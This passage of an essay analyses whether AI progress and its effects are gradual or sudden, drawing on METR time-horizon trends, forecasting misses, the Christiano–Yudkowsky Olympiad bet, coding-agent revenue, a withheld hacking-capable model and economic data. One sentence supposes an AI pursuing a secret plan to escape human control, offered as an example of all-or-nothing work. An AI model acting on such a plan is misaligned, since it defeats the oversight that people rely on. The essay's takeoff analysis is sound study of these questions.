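The ten-step example helps explain why horizons can grow so fast. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the AI can finish at those odds, so steady, modest gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in the horizon. Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which this simple model leaves out.

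The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Since then it has grown faster. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, about 12 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR published an update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). By then, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's growth over a year from 3.3-fold to tenfold.

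These values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite METR used at that time had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone could shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

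The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

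Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend but find that the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on METR's chart is evidence of regular progress measured in human time, and the same progress would look less regular in another unit.

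### Steady doubling and sudden usefulness

Whether a steady doubling in the horizon makes AI suddenly more useful depends on how long people's jobs are. If a company's jobs range from a minute to several months, with equal numbers in each doubling of length, then every doubling of the horizon brings the same number of new jobs within reach. But if nearly all of its jobs take a month and can't be divided, the horizon could double a dozen times from one minute with almost no effect, and the next doubling or two would bring nearly all of the jobs within reach.

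Most office work is more like the first company, because people can hand the short parts to AI and keep the rest. A secret plan to escape human control is more like the second company, because finishing a tenth of it achieves nothing. Given the same curve, Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore each be right about the effects he cares about most.

Users also differ in how much failure they can accept. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best 50% horizon was about two and a half hours, while the best 80% horizon was only 20 to 30 minutes. The gap is two to three doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, a user who needs 80% reliability waits about a year and a half longer than one who accepts 50%. This delays the benefit without making it more sudden. At 99% reliability, METR's fitted curve would put the same systems' horizon below a minute. The curve is unreliable that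 far out, and METR thinks it already understates the 80% horizons. Still, it suggests why a system that impresses a programmer may be no use to someone who can't check its work.

METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much valuable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems for the November update, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results probably reflect a real weakness in judgement. But "useful or not" is another all-or-nothing score, so it doesn't show whether the rejected designs were nearly good enough or hopeless. If models are improving at this work, the improvement may first appear as a sudden jump.

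### How forecasters fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025. One of Steinhardt's students had forecast only 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that date he was working at OpenAI, where he announced a system that had solved Olympiad problems at gold-medal level (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

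People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median estimate), with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about a working week.

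On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished problems, AI systems scored under 2% when it was released in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% the next year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

A benchmark score can climb much faster than that without a sudden leap in ability. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 98% in 14 months. The odds of solving a typical problem then go from 19 to 1 against to 49 to 1 in favour. If the improvement is steady, with the odds growing by the same factor of about 1.6 each month, the score climbs from 20% to 80% in about six months.

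A forecast can be badly wrong about speed without any break in the trend. For example, the time horizon rose from 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in two and a half months. At the old seven-month doubling time, that rise should have taken almost nine months. Opus 4.6 was therefore about six months ahead of the old trend, which is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and well within METR's margin of error.

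### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet has the same limitation. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

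In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky won, but by Christiano's reckoning this earned him only one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had.

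Gold also depends on reaching a cutoff, and AI systems' scores had already been rising. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's system had scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, and OpenAI's 2025 system scored 35. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With slightly different problems, systems of the same ability might have won gold earlier or later.

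Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that bursts of engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. But he said the bet's outcome would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

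The medal is evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It doesn't show whether the improvement was sudden, let alone whether its effects on the world would be. Testing that would have required measuring impact, such as what mathematicians or companies could do with the system that they couldn't do with the previous one. The two men never found a clear disagreement about impact to bet on.

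### Better loss, uncertain value

Bengio and colleagues write that scaling laws predict technical metrics, not value to users, so economic returns may not rise smoothly with the computing power used for training. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The model improved on its predecessors about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI discontinued it. Later that year, GPT-5 outperformed it on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power.

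With GPT-4.5, OpenAI paid for a large increase in scale and got the technical improvement it could have predicted, but this wasn't enough to keep the model on sale. Yudkowsky worried about the opposite case, in which a small technical advance might have an enormous effect. GPT-4.5 is a problem for anyone who infers a model's usefulness from its loss curve, though one product is weak evidence. It was also expensive to run, so a cheaper model of the same quality might have stayed on sale.

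## What happened when AI was put to use

An AI system can improve steadily for years before it changes much outside the laboratory. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham sorts the evidence into stages: what the system can do, how much it helps its users, who adopts it, what they use it for, and how hiring and wages then change. Each stage can lag behind the one before it and then catch up quickly.

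### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The technical change was modest. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to pay to use closely related models for most of that year. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that it was not fundamentally more capable than what the company already offered.

A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. By August 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra's investment research profile *Anthropic*. Governments reacted within months. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in March 2023, a US Senate committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive in May, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety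 in November.

Older models had similar underlying abilities but far fewer users, so a large advance in ability can't explain the jump in use when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was free, and people could use it without writing code. OpenAI had also trained it to hold a conversation, a technical improvement that benchmarks of the time hardly measured. These changes all came on the same day, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

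Drawing on this kind of experience, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people and institutions could adapt and regulators could act before the stakes got higher. The policy is an attempt to make AI's real-world impact follow its abilities more closely.

Holding models back has the opposite effect. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI spent the following months testing it and released it in March 2023. People who tried GPT-3.5 in December and GPT-4 in March saw two generations of progress in under four months. If a lab improves its models by the same amount every month but releases one only once a year, the public sees nothing for eleven months and then twelve months of progress at once. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano expected usefulness to rise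 smoothly apart from steps whose size depended on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

### Revenue from coding tools

That remark came from an exchange about Codex, then a new OpenAI model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he could not justify being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested that Christiano should win if revenue followed a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky himself if it looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure this.

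Starting from $10 million in 2021, Christiano's guess gives at most $320 million in 2026. Coding tools had far exceeded that by the beginning of the year. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, its coding agent, had run-rate revenue of over $2.5 billion, which is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates $2 billion for Cursor, a rival coding tool, and $1 billion for OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex. The three tools' combined revenue was about 17 times Christiano's maximum, although some of it may be counted twice because Cursor pays other companies for models. Revenue had roughly quadrupled each year instead of doubling.

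Claude Code is too new to show a long trend, but it has been one of the main sources of Anthropic's growth, and figures for the company's total revenue go back further. The figures for the end of 2025 and May 2026 come from Patience (2026), *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the latest comes from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*.

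| Period | Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Three years to February 2026 | Grew more than tenfold a year | Under 3.6 months |
| End of 2025 to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | About 2 months |
| Late May to end of October 2026 | $47 billion to $81 billion | About 6.5 months |

Growth sped up in early 2026 and then slowed, which looks like a bend in a steep curve. Christiano was badly wrong about the rate of growth, but the curve's shape is closer to the one he described.

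Revenue also depends on things other than how useful the models are. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic was also renting expensive short-term computing power to meet demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Yudkowsky had noted in 2021 that competition can hold down what companies earn from a tool even when its users gain a great deal.

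### The line that coding agents crossed

Users describe a sharper change than the revenue figures show. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Simon Willison, a programmer who tests most new models, calls the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025 incremental improvements (Willison, 2026). But he also found that they took coding agents across "an invisible line", from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work. Claude Code was already nine months old, and before those releases he had needed to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save time.

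The cause seems to have been gradual. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) credits most of a year of reinforcement learning, in which the companies trained models on programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Many programmers then tried the new agents over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January. Claude Code's revenue fits this timing, more than doubling in the first six weeks of 2026. Claude Code's share of public code changes on GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code) doubled in a month, to an estimated 4%.

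Willison's account is one enthusiast's view, written partly in hindsight. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also treats that month as a turning point, and its author stopped writing code by hand in late 2025. But the essay quotes Willison, so it isn't fully independent of his account.

By the following November, Willison had counted three such turning points in twelve months and wondered whether the newest model was a fourth (*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, 2026). One of them concerned computer games. In September 2026, Willison reassured an audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a person. Within a month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing Willison's dull strategy game and had made it "deeply entertaining". If models become able to do a new task like this every few months,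 each new use can arrive suddenly while their overall usefulness rises fairly steadily.

### How steady improvement affects adoption

Joshua Gans's economic model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why some users notice a line and others don't. AI can do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same. Gans compares this to a bridge whose supports are unevenly spaced, so that short spans are safe and long ones sag. Suppose 2-metre and 8-metre spans alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres will refuse to cross, even though the published average of 5 metres looks safe. If engineers double the number of supports, the average underfoot falls to 3.4 metres and the same person will cross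 the whole bridge.

In the full model, R is the error a user can tolerate divided by the AI's average error. A "blind" user, who can't tell which answers are reliable, has to use the AI for everything or nothing. If a flawless AI is worth 1, using this one for everything is worth

1 − 1/R

This is negative when R is below 1, so the blind user doesn't use the AI. An informed user, who can see how reliable each answer is, uses only the reliable ones and benefits from the start. Gans's formulas give the following values as a share of what a flawless AI would provide.

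| R | Blind user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |

The AI's average error halves from each row to the next. The blind user gains nothing from the first halving and half of the total possible gain from the second. The informed user's gains don't jump in this way. A programmer who can quickly check code is closer to the informed user, while a company deciding whether to put AI into every employee's workflow is closer to the blind one.

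In this model, the blind user's benefit starts at zero when R reaches 1 and then climbs, but use jumps from no tasks to all of them. Revenue from customers who pay by use could therefore jump when they have barely begun to benefit. Users also tolerate different amounts of error, so they cross the threshold at different times. That would smooth total revenue, and it may be why Anthropic's revenue growth sped up rather than revenue jumping, even though individual programmers felt a sudden change. The model explains how a threshold can arise but doesn't predict when one will, because it assumes that an AI's knowledge is scattered at random and that its gaps shrink evenly.

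### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the public evidence showed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

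A seven-month jump is tiny by the standard of AI Impacts, which was interested only in jumps of at least ten years. The response was far out of proportion to its size. A company withheld its best product, and in June the US government placed a related model under export controls three days after Anthropic released it with safeguards against security work. Willison recounts that users didn't get it back until 1 July.

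Part of the explanation is that attackers must exploit a flaw as well as know about it to do harm, so a moderate gain in the scarcer of these skills can matter a great deal. The restricted release also gave the new ability to the chosen organisations all at once and to nobody else. This gave defenders a head start, but it prevented people outside the group from watching the danger grow. If a similar model had leaked, or a less careful developer had published one, attackers would have gained in a day what a gradual release would have spread over months. The episode is weak evidence about how much damage such an ability would do in general use, because Anthropic and the government prevented that use.

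### Mathematics

AI systems had climbed from about 25% to near the top of the FrontierMath benchmark by September 2026, and results on long-standing open problems followed. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers of n digits in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which mathematicians had widely believed was impossible (Scott Aaronson, October 2026, "The Mathocalypse"). On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that its model Claude had produced to settle the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026, "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?").

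AI can solve several famous problems close together partly because the ones still open are those that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. An AI slightly weaker than those mathematicians will solve almost none of them, while one that is somewhat stronger may solve several in a few weeks. So even if AI improves steadily through the human range, the number of famous problems it solves will stay at zero for a long time and then rise suddenly. An obscure problem that few people have tried may need only a competent effort.

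In mathematics, very little delayed AI's impact once it had the ability. A computer can check a formal proof, and nobody needs a licence or a new factory to use a theorem. Mathematics may be a poor guide to most other work, because in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

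The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought AI research would follow the same pattern as mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Some AI research has results that can be checked quickly, such as whether a program runs faster. But a large training run, unlike a proof, takes weeks and a great deal of hardware.

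### The whole economy

None of this had yet changed national output much. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Companies spent most of the construction money on imports, which add to other countries' output. The estimated gains came from spending on AI rather than from using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from use "debatable and not large".

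Forecasters had expected something like this. In October 2025, Cunningham noted that forecasting platforms predicted rapid progress in AI but little change in economic variables. He added that two prominent academic estimates of AI's effect on growth, 0.06% and 1% a year, in effect assumed that AI would stop improving. In a model by Epoch AI that allowed for continued improvement, world output grew tenfold by 2034, when AI automated all work.

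Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their argument has some historical support. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly factories gained from electricity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, once factories had been rebuilt around many small motors.

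Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a related pattern the "productivity J-curve". When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time on training and reorganisation. Statisticians count the cost of that time but miss most of the value it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, when the investment pays off, it is too high. On this account, AI's effect on output could rise quite steeply after years of weak figures, even if the technology didn't jump at that point. But the figures would also be weak if AI simply weren't very useful, so they aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

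Output statistics can also miss sudden change. John Wentworth argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that they can hide very large advances, because whatever becomes abundant also becomes cheap. Suppose an economy spends $90 on haircuts and $10 on computing. Computing then becomes a thousand times cheaper and people buy a thousand times as much of it, so they still spend $10. At the old prices output has risen a hundredfold, but at the new prices the same change is a rise of only 11%. If statisticians keep updating the prices while the change happens gradually, measured output roughly doubles.

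Wentworth's point is a good reason to distrust smooth output curves as evidence of smooth technological progress, and it adds to Kokotajlo's objection that power can shift before output does. But it probably doesn't explain much of what Furman found, because AI companies' revenue was still about a thousandth of world output.

### Christiano's revenue test

AI revenue may therefore give earlier evidence than world output does. In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano proposed using it to compare the slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff views. On the slow view, general AI systems will generate tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will generate less, but its supporters hadn't specified how much less. Christiano spread their prediction evenly across the six orders of magnitude from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, giving each a one-in-six chance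 of containing the level revenue reaches before takeoff.

Christiano thought revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. At that level, it had passed two of the six steps. Revenue had a two-thirds chance of getting that far on the fast view and was expected to on the slow view, so the evidence favours the slow view by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four steps and the factor is 3. Someone who started with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, as Christiano once did, would now put it at one in seven.

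OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level in July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd's figure is annualised, and actual revenue over a full year was lower. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, according to Sacra. But at these growth rates, revenue over a full year would reach the annualised figure within months.

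Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who leans towards a fast takeoff, rejected the test. He doesn't think language models are early versions of AGI, so his view of AGI implies nothing about how much they will earn. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't determine how quickly tritium decays. It would be a mistake to treat the law as predicting that every decay rate is equally likely, and then count the actual rate as evidence against it. Byrnes also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. Christiano's bold prediction, about tens of trillions, remained untested.

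Christiano replied that if weaker AI systems transform the world before AGI arrives, then takeoff was slow, however AGI is defined. Anyone who believes in fast takeoff must therefore expect revenue from these weaker systems to level off, and should be able to say roughly at what level.

I find that part of the reply hard to escape, but the factor of three depends entirely on the even spread.

Someone who gave only a 10% chance to revenue levelling off below $100 billion should shift by a factor of about 1.1. Yudkowsky seems to have been close to this position. Yudkowsky and Christiano records that in 2021 he listed a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions among the things that might exist in ten years without AGI. Christiano accepted that a believer could place all the expected levelling-off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, though he saw no principled reason to. Such a person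 would not need to revise their view until AI revenue had grown another tenfold.
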